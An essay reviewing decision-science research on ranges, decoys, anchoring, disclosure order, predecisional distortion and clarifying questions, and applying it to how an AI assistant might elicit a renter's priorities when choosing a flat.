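This might suggest that an assistant has to show at least two options before asking for weights. But another of Hsee's experiments indicates that a range can do the same job. It involved 202 students and two CD players, one that held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and one that held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. Everyone knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Half of them also read that ratings for most players ran from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*,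 give the average amounts people would pay:

| What people knew | Saw | Low-distortion player | 20-disc player |
|---|---|---|---|
| No range | Both players | $228 | $204 |
| No range | One player | $212 | $256 |
| Range of distortion ratings | Both players | $222 | $186 |
| Range of distortion ratings | One player | $222 | $177 |

People's preference depended on whether they saw one player or both when they weren't told the range of distortion among players on the market. If one sentence gave them that range, they preferred the low-distortion player either way, so the sentence had the same effect on the ranking as seeing the other player.

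Hsee and colleagues then tested how much information people need. They asked 294 students to rate the potential of a university applicant from 0 to 10, based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score.

| What students knew about the exam | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
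| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew only the average divided the four scores into good and bad and made little distinction within each group, while students who knew the range told all four apart. This suggests that telling a newcomer "the average rent is £1,250" is less useful than telling them the lowest and highest rents.

However, telling people the range also influences them. Hsee and colleagues note that a gap of 20 points between two applicants looks larger if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800. If an assistant reports that the rents on a shortlist span a narrow range, a £50 difference could likewise look large. The risk should be smaller for features people already know well, since Beattie and Baron found that ranges affected only judgements of unfamiliar ones.

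### When comparison exaggerates

People usually compare several flats but live in only one. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that such comparisons lead people to overestimate how much some differences will affect their happiness. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus and to rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, how they would feel. Some students rated how they would feel about all four possible sales figures, while others saw only one.

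| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw all four figures | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| Students who saw one figure | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

People who saw a single figure cared a lot about whether anyone had bought the book, but hardly cared how many people had. Hsee and Zhang call the first difference qualitative and the second quantitative, and they think comparing options exaggerates mainly quantitative differences. Some of the gap between ratings of a single figure and ratings of several side by side may reflect how people use rating scales, because someone who sees only "80 copies" has no reason to save the top of the scale for 240.

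Another of their experiments used real experiences. Students in China could recall a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of the students given the choice, 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. But among students assigned one combination without knowing about the other, those who recalled a success were much happier, averaging 2.41 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with −0.71 for those who recalled a failure. The larger chocolate looked better when the two were compared, but its size made no detectable difference to how much people enjoyed eating it.

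Hsee and Zhang give the example of choosing between a 3,000-square-foot house within walking distance of work and a 4,000-square-foot house an hour's drive away. They expect people to overestimate the benefit of the extra space but not the burden of the drive. To avoid such mistakes, they advise people to consider each option separately, write down an overall impression, and take a break before the next. They didn't test this advice. They also accept that comparing options is better when the goal isn't enjoyment, such as when a college wants to admit the most able students. Similarly, a renter saving for a deposit has reason to care about £100 a month, even if it doesn't affect how they feel about the flat.

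The evidence for distinction bias is mixed. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies with 824 online participants. It replicated the result with the poems, but not the result of a study in which people dealt with lists of positive or negative words. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other replication attempt. The effect therefore has better support for imagined outcomes than for real ones.

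In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) argues that the reversals don't by themselves show which kind of evaluation to trust. That seems right, because the answer depends on whether the difference between the options matters in use. A student who buys the smaller dictionary will notice the missing entries when looking up a term, even if they never saw the larger one. But a renter may never notice that their living room is two square metres smaller than one they saw in another flat.

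Swing weighting can also have this problem, since people compare the two ends of a range. A renter might give many points to the swing from 35 to 65 square metres because the numbers look far apart. An assistant could reduce the risk by asking what it would be like to live in 35 square metres, and separately in 65, before asking how much the difference matters.

### What to show before asking for weights

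An assistant should give the range of each objective before asking for weights. It can do this in a few sentences without showing a menu, which avoids tying the weights to three particular flats and any decoys or anchors they might introduce. This doesn't help with objectives the renter has forgotten, which in effect get a weight of zero.

The assistant should probably give the range across all the flats the renter could actually take, because the range of a shortlist can change when a flat joins or leaves it. If the range changes, the assistant should recalculate the weights itself, because people adjust them poorly. When value rises steadily along each range, it can multiply each weight by the new range divided by the old one, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. For the renter who gave commuting twice the weight of rent across the wider market, the weights for flats A and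 B alone become 0.44 for commuting and 0.56 for rent. Flat A then scores higher than flat B whichever range is used.

A range shows how an option compares with others on the market, but not what the difference is like to live with. The students who learned the range of distortion ratings were willing to pay more for the player near the best end, though they weren't told whether anyone could hear the difference. Most renters already know what an extra half-hour on a train feels like. But for an unfamiliar measure, such as an energy rating or a noise level in decibels, they also need to know what each end of the range means in practice, like the likely heating bill or whether they could sleep with the window open.

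## How the options shown change choices and valuations

An assistant can describe the range of rents without showing any flats, but eventually the renter has to look at some. Each flat on a shortlist can affect how likely the renter is to choose the others, even if nobody would take it.

### Decoys and compromises

Suppose the assistant is going to show a renter flats A and B from this list, and might add a third.

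| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | 50 minutes |
| B | £1,200 | 25 minutes |
| C | £1,250 | 30 minutes |
| D | £1,600 | 10 minutes |

Flat C costs more than B and is further from the office, so B dominates C. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every listed respect and better in at least one. A does not dominate C, because C has a shorter commute than A. Marketing researchers call an option like C a decoy. The attraction effect is the finding that adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that dominates it, which here is B. Adding D instead of C would make B the middle option. The compromise effect is the finding that people choose an option more often, relative to its original rival, when a new option puts it in the middle.

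Both effects conflict with a principle that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A to B after another flat joins the list. For groups of people there is a weaker condition called regularity, which says that adding options to a menu cannot raise the share of people who choose one of the original options. If menu S is part of a larger menu T, then for any option x in S,

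Pr(x chosen from S) ≥ Pr(x chosen from T)

If 100 renters split evenly between A and B, and 60 of them choose B once C is added to the list, regularity fails and at least ten renters have changed their ranking of A and B. The compromise effect is harder to interpret. If adding D takes 15 renters from A and 5 from B, B leads A by 45 to 35, even if nobody has changed their ranking. But it would be odd if most of the people who chose D, the closest and most expensive flat, had previously chosen A, the furthest and cheapest.

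Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, first demonstrated the attraction effect, with 153 business students who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and televisions. In one comparison between groups, adding a decoy raised the share of students choosing a particular car from 44% to 66%. The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The options that had dominated a decoy got 56% of choices with the decoy present and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier choices.

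The best-known example of the compromise effect comes from Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992). People split evenly between a Minolta camera at $170 and a better one at $240. When another group could also choose a top model at $470, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the original two cameras, the share choosing the $240 model rose from 50% to 72%.

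Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, argues that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option they can best justify. A renter who can't decide between lower rent and a shorter commute can justify choosing B because it is clearly better than C or is a sensible middle course. Consistent with this, both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others, so a renter who has to explain the choice to a partner may be more susceptible to them than one who lives alone.

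Choosing the middle option can also be reasonable. Newcomers who know only that they want an average commute for the city can infer from the shortlist what an average commute is. This works if the shortlist is a fair sample of the market, but not if the assistant added flat D for some other reason.

### Do decoys work outside tables of numbers?

In most of the early experiments, people saw only two numbers for each option. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) tested whether the attraction effect depended on this format. In one study, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516, and some also saw a decoy, a 23% chance of winning $507. In another, 240 people chose between televisions at $503 and $350, with or without a $339 decoy that had a much worse picture. The table shows the share of people who chose the option the decoy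 was meant to help.

| How people learned about the options | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning as a percentage | 14% | 28% |
| Chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| Picture quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |

The decoys worked only when people saw numbers. The fall in the last row was borderline significant and did not appear again when the researchers repeated the study with about 4,000 web users.

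Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies. They found significant attraction effects in four of the five with purely numerical descriptions, and in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or words. In another 27, people tasted drinks, looked at photographs or otherwise judged at least one feature for themselves, and none of these studies produced a significant attraction effect. In one of them, people chose between a small flat with an ocean view and a larger one facing other apartments, and the decoy was a slightly smaller version of the second flat with a dirty window. The larger flat's share was 43% without the decoy and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

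Decoys can put people off the options they resemble. When Frederick and colleagues added "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice between two bottled waters, the share choosing the other spring water fell from 70% to 52%. Similarly, a renter who sees a damp flat may think less of a dry one in the same building.

Yang and Lynn independently reported in 2014 that decoys failed with images and verbal descriptions. Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that nobody should expect a decoy to work if people can't easily see that another option dominates it, or if they already firmly prefer one of the two main options. This fairly defends the effect as evidence against standard theories of choice, under which it should never occur. But it also implies that decoys will often fail in practice, since people choosing real products often have firm preferences.

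*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the format, layout and order of the options. The journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected data. The 2,293 participants chose products in six categories, including apartments rated for size and location. Of the people who chose one of the two main options, about 60% picked the one that the decoy favoured (50% would mean no effect). The figure was 62% for tables of numbers and 58% for bar graphs. For apartments, laptops and cars, whose ratings were new to this experiment, it was 59% for tables and 57% for graphs.

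The order of the options on the page mattered more than the format. The effect was strongest, at 66%, when people saw the decoy first, then the option that dominated it, then the competitor. It was weakest, at 56%, when the competitor was between the other two. People probably compare neighbouring options more, which makes it easier to notice that the decoy is worse.

These results show that decoys can work without numerals, but they don't contradict what Frederick and colleagues found with photographs. The length of a bar conveys a quantity almost as precisely as a number does, whereas people have to judge the view in a photograph for themselves. An assistant that lists rents and commuting times in a table is using the format in which decoys work best.

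Asking people to rate options before choosing may also make decoys more effective. In one of the television studies, everyone saw photographs, but some people rated the picture quality before choosing. In that group, the decoy raised the favoured television's share from 34% to 41%, while it had no significant effect on people who chose before rating. This evidence is tentative, because a similar study with gambles found no attraction effect in either order.

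Outside the laboratory, the effect looks small. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million purchases from a British supermarket chain. They identified pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated, and estimated which other wines were on sale in the same shop on the same day. When one of the pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines, its share rose by roughly 1%. The effect was weak or absent among people who bought wine often.

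The study did not randomly assign wines to shops, and the researchers had to infer each shop's selection from what customers bought. Frequent buyers may also judge quality differently from the online ratings the study used. Still, the difference between frequent and occasional buyers fits the idea that experienced buyers rely less on comparisons with the other wines on the shelf. Most renters are more like the occasional buyers, since they choose a flat only every few years.

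### Arbitrary first answers, consistent later ones

A number that describes none of the options can still influence what people are willing to pay, an effect called anchoring. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 MBA students whether they would buy each of six products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something. The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest digits to the fifth with the highest.

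| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

The digits are irrelevant to what a keyboard is worth, yet students with high digits offered about three times as much for it as students with low digits. But more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that people's first valuation depends partly on an arbitrary starting point and their later valuations follow sensibly from it. One student's answers would look reasonable on their own, so the effect of the digits is visible only when students are compared.

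In another experiment, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The researchers first asked some of them whether they would do it for 10 cents, and the rest whether they would do it for 50 cents. The 50-cent group then asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them persisted over nine rounds of listening.

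Later studies found weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak anchoring for everyday goods and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) pooled 53 studies and found a moderate effect, notably smaller than in the first experiments. Anchors seem to affect valuations, but a random number probably won't usually triple them.

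Prices that people have become used to may matter more than random numbers. In *Mistake #37* (2006), Simonsohn and Loewenstein studied 928 American households that had moved between cities. Those from expensive cities rented more expensive homes than those from cheap cities, even after the researchers accounted for differences in wealth and taste. Those who later moved again within the new city adjusted their spending towards local prices. So a renter who states a budget before seeing any listings may give a figure that suits their previous city, and asking first doesn't protect that answer from anchoring.

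### Hearing about the options one at a time

The experiments on decoys and anchors varied what people saw before they answered, but answers can also depend on whether people know that more options are coming. Economists have studied this with contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner lake. One test of these surveys is whether people would pay more for a larger improvement than for a smaller one it includes.

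Bateman, Cole and colleagues (2004), in *On visible choice sets and scope sensitivity*, asked people to value a nested set of improvements to a lake in Norfolk, England. They varied whether people valued the smaller or larger improvements first, and what people knew at the start. With advance disclosure, people heard about every improvement before valuing any. With stepwise disclosure, they valued one before learning that there was another.

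People were willing to pay more for larger improvements in every version. The order of the improvements changed how much the values rose with size under stepwise disclosure, but not under advance disclosure. People who started with the smallest improvement, unaware that others would follow, gave higher values to it and to the ones they saw next. Perhaps they offered most of what they would pay for the lake for the first improvement, then had to go higher for the larger ones to stay consistent. That would resemble coherent arbitrariness, with people's own first answer as the anchor.

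A second experiment gave less clear results. Bateman, Cameron and Tsoumas (2006), in *Investigating the Characteristics of Stated Preferences for Reducing the Impacts of Air Pollution*, interviewed 188 students about two schemes, one to reduce the harm that vehicle emissions do to human health and one to reduce the harm that power station emissions do to plants. Some students also valued both schemes together. The table gives the median amount that each group would pay.

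| Disclosure | Order of valuation | Health | Plants | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | Health, both | £52 | | £70 |
| Stepwise | Health, plants, both | £55 | £30 | £77.50 |
| Stepwise | Plants, health | £70 | £47.50 | |
| Advance | Health, both | £50 | | £100 |
| Advance | Health, plants, both | £50 | £45 | £90 |

When the researchers compared values for the same scheme across groups, only one of 23 tests showed a significant difference. Under stepwise disclosure, people would pay more for the plant scheme if they valued it first (£47.50) than if they valued it after the health scheme (£30). This matches the lake study, since people valued the plant scheme least. But chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, and the means for these two groups differed in the opposite direction because a few people gave very large amounts.

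The experiment also couldn't test whether advance disclosure removes the effect of order, because no group with advance disclosure valued the plant scheme first. Each group had only 28 to 40 students. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the earlier finding, although it suggests that disclosure makes little difference to some valuations.

People offered less for two schemes together than the sum of their offers for each, even when they knew about all the schemes in advance. With advance disclosure, the group that valued all three offered an average of £72 for health and £45 for plants, a total of £117, but £104 for the two together. With stepwise disclosure, the separate offers totalled £139 and the joint offer was £113. The gap may be reasonable, because someone who has already paid for one environmental improvement may care less about a second. An assistant therefore shouldn't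 expect to find the value of a package by adding up what people say about its parts, even if they know the whole package in advance.

Disclosure may also change people's answers through strategy rather than bias. People who know that several public schemes are under discussion may, for example, give a low figure for one to favour another. Bateman and colleagues acknowledge this in the air-pollution study and assume that people treated the schemes independently. The problem is less likely with flats, since a renter has little reason to mislead an assistant about which one they want.

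### Does practice reveal a preference or fix one?

If people's first answers are unreliable, a survey could give them practice. In *Contrasting NOAA Guidelines with Learning Design Contingent Valuation* (2008), Bateman, Burgess and colleagues asked people to value several goods in turn. For each good, the survey named a price, asked whether the person would pay it, and then asked about a higher price after a yes or a lower price after a no. In such surveys, the first price usually anchors people, so their second answer implies a different value from their first. This inconsistency shrank as people valued more goods, and the researchers concluded that people learn their preferences through practice rather than basing later answers on an arbitrary first one.

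This result supports Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, but it's unclear whether people are learning what the goods are worth to them or just getting used to an unfamiliar kind of question.

Stable answers alone can't show whether people have discovered a preference or settled on an arbitrary one, because coherent arbitrariness also predicts stable answers. A better test is whether similar people who start with different answers converge with practice.

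The evidence from this test is mixed. The two groups in the noise experiment continued to give different valuations, and bids in the markets for Tufano's vinegar drink started out similar but diverged with practice. People who moved between cities, however, came to spend more like their new neighbours. They had lived with local prices and homes for years, while the people in the noise experiment only heard more of the same noise and learned nothing about what a fair payment would be. But even the movers might have adopted a local standard rather than discovered one of their own. An assistant that gets the same answer from a renter five times should therefore be cautious about treating this as better evidence than a single answer.

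### A partial menu and the full set

Showing people a few options has different effects from telling them about everything on offer. When people see only some of the options, their answers depend on which ones someone else picked, and they may not know how. The assistant could add flat C or D without the renter realising that most flats on the market look nothing like either. When the options are revealed in stages, people also have to commit to an answer before they learn what the other options are. The lake study suggests that telling people about everything first can remove this problem.

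Showing people every available option doesn't entirely stop the set from influencing their choices. Supermarket shoppers can see the whole shelf, and what is on it still seems to affect what they buy. A full set can contain decoys and middle options, just as a shortlist can. But a full set reflects what is really available, so what people infer from it about typical prices or commutes is more likely to be true.

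"Everything" also meant only two or three schemes in these surveys, and nobody told the students what else their money could do for the environment. A city may have thousands of flats to let, and a renter who scrolled through them all would probably stop paying attention long before the end. To tell people about so many options in advance, an assistant therefore has to describe them, for example by saying how many flats there are, what they cost, and how it chose the shortlist. None of these experiments tested whether such a description works as well as showing every option.

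An assistant could try to avoid decoys by leaving out any flat that another dominates. But it can judge dominance only on the features it has recorded. Flat C is worse than flat B on rent and commuting time, but the renter might still prefer flat C for its garden.

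## What answering first protects, and what it costs

Seeing a shortlist can change the reasons people give for a choice as well as the choice itself. A renter who loves a flat with a forty-minute commute may decide that commuting never mattered much. An assistant that asks about priorities then will record the new view. If it asks before showing the flats, the renter can compare the new view with their earlier answer.

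### Criteria that bend towards a favourite

In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), 73 students assessed applicants for the job of police chief. They rated education as more important when the male applicant was well educated (8.27) than when he wasn't (7.07), but they did not do the same for a female applicant. The students changed their view of what the job required, even though they didn't think the men and women had different strengths.

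In a third experiment, with 117 people, some participants rated the importance of the criteria before they read about the applicant. Committing themselves first eliminated the discrimination that appeared among the other participants. An assistant that asks renters for their priorities before showing any flats gets a similar commitment.

The discrimination itself did not replicate. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) combined materials from the first experiment and a later study, with a much larger sample. Uhlmann was one of the researchers. Male evaluators favoured female candidates, and a candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Participants who considered themselves especially objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of women. Attitudes may have changed in fifteen years, and some participants may have guessed the study's purpose,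 since those who had taken part in similar research were more likely to favour women. The replication did not test whether the result on commitment holds up.

A large experiment by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed, provides better evidence for commitment. Participants read about studies that compared day care with care at home. Some assigned children at random, and others used statistical matching. People tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, but this bias disappeared among those who had said which method was more valid before learning the results.

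That experiment concerned judgements about evidence, where some answers are better than others regardless of what people want. But a renter who decides that quiet matters more than a short commute hasn't necessarily made a mistake. To tell whether committing to priorities first would help renters, we need to know how people's priorities change while they are choosing.

### How a favourite changes the evidence

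People start to favour an option well before they decide, and then tend to interpret new information as supporting it. *The distortion of information during decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) called this predecisional distortion. It found the effect both in people who had a preference from the start and in people who developed one along the way, and in both groups the effect was larger than the better-known tendency to justify a decision afterwards. *Predecisional distortion of product information* (Russo, Meloy and Medvec, 1998), a later study of consumer choices, found that the effect was about twice as large as that tendency and occurred even when nobody had to choose.

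*Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews how researchers measure people's tendency to interpret new information in favour of the option they already prefer. Participants learn about the options one feature at a time. After each feature, they evaluate the information and say which option they currently prefer. The researchers then check whether that preference predicts how participants evaluate the next feature, often using ratings from people who weren't choosing as a baseline. In one study, some descriptions, such as "tasteful, newly renovated interiors", were the same for both apartments, but people still interpreted them in favour of the apartment they preferred at the time.

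So the order of information matters even if everyone eventually sees all of it. According to DeKay, putting the information that favours one option first typically changes the share of people choosing it by 20 to 30 percentage points. An assistant that describes a flat's balcony first and the traffic noise last might get a different answer from one that does the reverse. Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove the distortion. But studies of doctors making diagnoses found that early information had either no more influence than later information, or less.

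Recommending only one flat may not avoid the problem. Bond, Carlson and colleagues argue in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (2007) that people form an initial assessment of an option even when they have nothing to compare it with.

How much importance people give to different features can change too. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak's *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004) asked 80 students to rate the desirability and importance of several features of a job, then gave them two imaginary offers.

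| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Workspace | Private office | Cubicle |
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Holiday | Minimal | More generous |

The researchers also told half the students that Splendor was in a lively area with good shops and restaurants and that Bonnie's Best was in a dull industrial one, and told the other half the opposite. When Splendor had the better location, 92% chose it, and when Bonnie's Best did, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. After choosing, the students who picked Splendor gave commuting and office space more weight than those who picked Bonnie's Best, although the two groups hadn't differed reliably beforehand. Good restaurants near an office seem to have made students care more about the length of the journey there by making one job the favourite, even though they are no reason to care more about it.

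Simon and colleagues call this a coherence shift, because people's views of the features shift toward supporting the same option. They explain it with a model in which people's views of the features and of the options influence each other. A short commute makes a job more attractive, and finding the job attractive makes a short commute seem more important.

A second experiment tested whether the shift happens before people commit. Another 80 students considered the same two jobs without the information about location. They were told to hold off on a final decision because another company might buy one of the employers. When they rated the features again, those leaning towards Bonnie's Best had already shifted their ratings in its favour. The change among those leaning towards Splendor was small and not statistically significant at that stage. The evidence for an early shift is weaker here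 than in Russo's studies. Commuting was the only feature whose importance changed significantly with the choice.

The shift may be largest when a decision is close. *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* reports five experiments in which people chose between snacks that differed in how enjoyable and how nutritious they were. Ratings of both features moved in favour of the chosen snack, and they moved more when the two snacks started with similar overall ratings. If the same is true of flats, a renter's weights will be least stable when two flats are nearly tied, which is also when small differences in weights can decide the result.

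### How long the change lasts

These changes often seem to fade. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the job experiment with 28 students and asked them to rate the features again a week later. A score for how strongly the desirability ratings supported the chosen job rose from 0.41 before the offers to 0.95 at the time of the decision, then fell to 0.10. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes. The researchers conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and aren't bound by them later.

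The first experiment supports a full recovery more clearly in how desirable people find a feature than in how important they find it. On a scale from 0 to 8, importance ratings for features on which the chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.57, and were still at 4.75 a week later. With only 28 students, it's hard to say whether this was a lasting change or noise.

If a renter's priorities shift only while they are choosing, an assistant shouldn't save the priorities they report straight after the choice for future searches. It might store a preference for short commutes that was mostly a way of justifying one flat. It could use the answers from before the search instead, or ask again a few weeks later. But even a temporary shift can have lasting results, because a renter who briefly stops caring about commuting can sign a year's lease on a flat far from work.

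### Thinking about features before seeing options

People may get some protection without formally stating their priorities. DeKay describes a study in which predecisional distortion disappeared when people first read detailed descriptions of the features the options might have. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, tested whether this kind of preparation also protects people from irrelevant influences.

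In their first study, 68 students chose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one. The pages had either dollar bills or clouds pictured in the corners, meant to make students think about price or comfort. Among students with no preparation, 46.7% of those who saw dollar bills chose the cheaper backpack, compared with 11.1% of those who saw clouds. Other students had first read about the materials, stitching and padding that backpacks can have, without learning anything about the two on offer. In that group, the dollar bills didn't make students more likely to choose the cheaper backpack, and only 7.1% of those who saw them chose it.

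In two further studies, the same kind of preparation weakened the effects of wording and decoys. A fourth study found similar results when people listed the possible features themselves. These results are encouraging because an assistant can more easily give a short description of the market than a menu free of decoys. They also strengthen the case for telling renters the range of rents and commutes before asking how much each matters to them.

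However, the first study had only about 17 students in each of its four groups. The preparation may also have influenced students, because the text explained that thicker padding stops the contents of a backpack from jabbing its owner, which is a good reason to pay more. The dollar bills may not have swayed some students because the text had already persuaded them to buy the comfortable backpack.

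A study of real decisions suggests that preparing people to answer, including by showing them examples, can improve their answers as well as protect them. According to Carlson and Bond, Wright and Kriewall (1980) surveyed high school students about colleges and used the answers to predict where they would apply a year later. One group first received a list of college features and some sample profiles, thought about their preferences, and made a practice choice. Their answers predicted their applications better than the answers of students who hadn't prepared.

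An AI system could also ask people to describe their ideal option first. In *When More Is Less and Less Is More*, Alexander Chernev (2003) found that people with an ideal in mind had a stronger preference for the option they chose from a large assortment, but a weaker one when the assortment was small, perhaps because a small set is less likely to contain anything close to their ideal. This suggests that describing an ideal flat could help a renter with a hundred listings but make a shortlist of three disappointing. However, a stronger preference only shows that someone is less inclined to change their mind, not that they chose well.

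### Deciding before seeing what the AI suggests

An AI system's suggestion can also become an early favourite. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI system's advice, including having them make their own decision first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply giving an explanation, but people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced reliance most.

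Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the tool's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, so their judgements were more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When they disagreed with the tool, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

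In creative work, the concern is fixation, in which people who have seen an example produce variations on it. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, gave 60 people a visual design task. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to an initial example than those who didn't, and they produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality.

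*Timing Matters*, by Qin and colleagues (2025), compares the two orders. Sixty people came up with ideas for a piece of writing, using a language model either from the beginning or after thinking on their own. Those who used it from the beginning had fewer original ideas and felt less confident in their creativity.

A renter doesn't need original preferences, so having fewer original ideas is a loss only if the first few listings stop them from thinking of something they would have wanted anyway. The experiments on writing and design make this plausible, as does the earlier finding that sample objectives didn't help people list more of their own. But none of these studies tested it on people choosing a home.

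### Checking less after answering questions

Asking first can also make people less careful with the assistant's reply. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that people who answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the response and accepted more of its mistakes.

In the experiment, 180 participants each used a simulated assistant for three everyday decisions, such as finding an apartment, buying a car or planning a trip. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the person hadn't yet stated. For example, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week, but could install it themselves or have someone else do it. Half the participants answered two questions about such preferences before getting a response, while the other half got a response straight away.

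One of the three responses met every requirement, and each of the other two broke one. A faulty response about the lock might recommend one that the person could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the fault by checking each response against them.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
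| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The group without questions took longer even over correct responses, so dealing with faults doesn't explain all of its extra time. People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their needs better, were more satisfied, and saw less need to double-check its work. But their general trust in the assistant wasn't significantly higher, so they seem to have concluded only that it had understood this particular task.

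People were most likely to miss faults in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of responses with a fault there and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere, which is close to the 39% for people who answered no questions. They also pointed out 23% of the faults in the parts it had asked about and 37% of the others. So if an assistant asks whether a renter wants a furnished flat, then recommends one that fits the answer but has too large a deposit, the renter may be less likely to notice the deposit if it belongs to the same part of the decision as the question.

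The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept whatever the assistant gave them, and may not have made them worse overall at telling good responses from bad ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty responses was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Accepting responses more readily saves effort when the response is right. In the group without questions, some of the correct responses that people rejected probably didn't suit them, because the assistant had picked their unstated preferences at random. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of responses to 11% when the assistant asked questions.

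How much this matters in practice depends partly on how often assistants make mistakes. Two-thirds of the responses in the experiment were faulty, so people had more chances to notice problems than they would with a good assistant. They might be even less careful if they rarely found a mistake. But they might check more carefully when real money is involved, since nobody in the experiment had to live with the apartment or pay for the car.

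The experiment can't show whether people became less careful because they had answered questions or because the responses were personalised. The assistant used people's answers in its responses, so the parts it had asked about also matched their stated preferences. A paragraph that reflects someone's wishes may look right to them at a glance, even if they never answered a question about it. Zheng and colleagues didn't try to separate the two causes because real assistants usually combine them. Another experiment could separate them by personalising every response based on earlier conversations, but asking only some people questions first.

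The study also didn't compare asking before showing options with asking afterward. Both groups had a list of requirements from the start, and neither saw any alternatives before the response. An assistant that shows several flats and then asks questions might cause the same drop in checking when it makes its final recommendation.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should do extra checks on the parts of a response that draw on people's answers, since people may check those parts less. They also suggest asking people to compare a recommendation with their requirements. That would take the renter some effort, so an assistant might ask only about important requirements, such as the deposit or the moving date. It could do its own extra checks for every flat without bothering the renter.

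### Keeping a first answer without being bound by it

Committing to criteria stops people from changing them to suit a favourite, but also from correcting a mistake. This is a serious problem because Bond and colleagues found that people's first lists were very incomplete. A renter who treats their first list as final may reject a flat they would have loved, or accept one without noticing that it has no storage.

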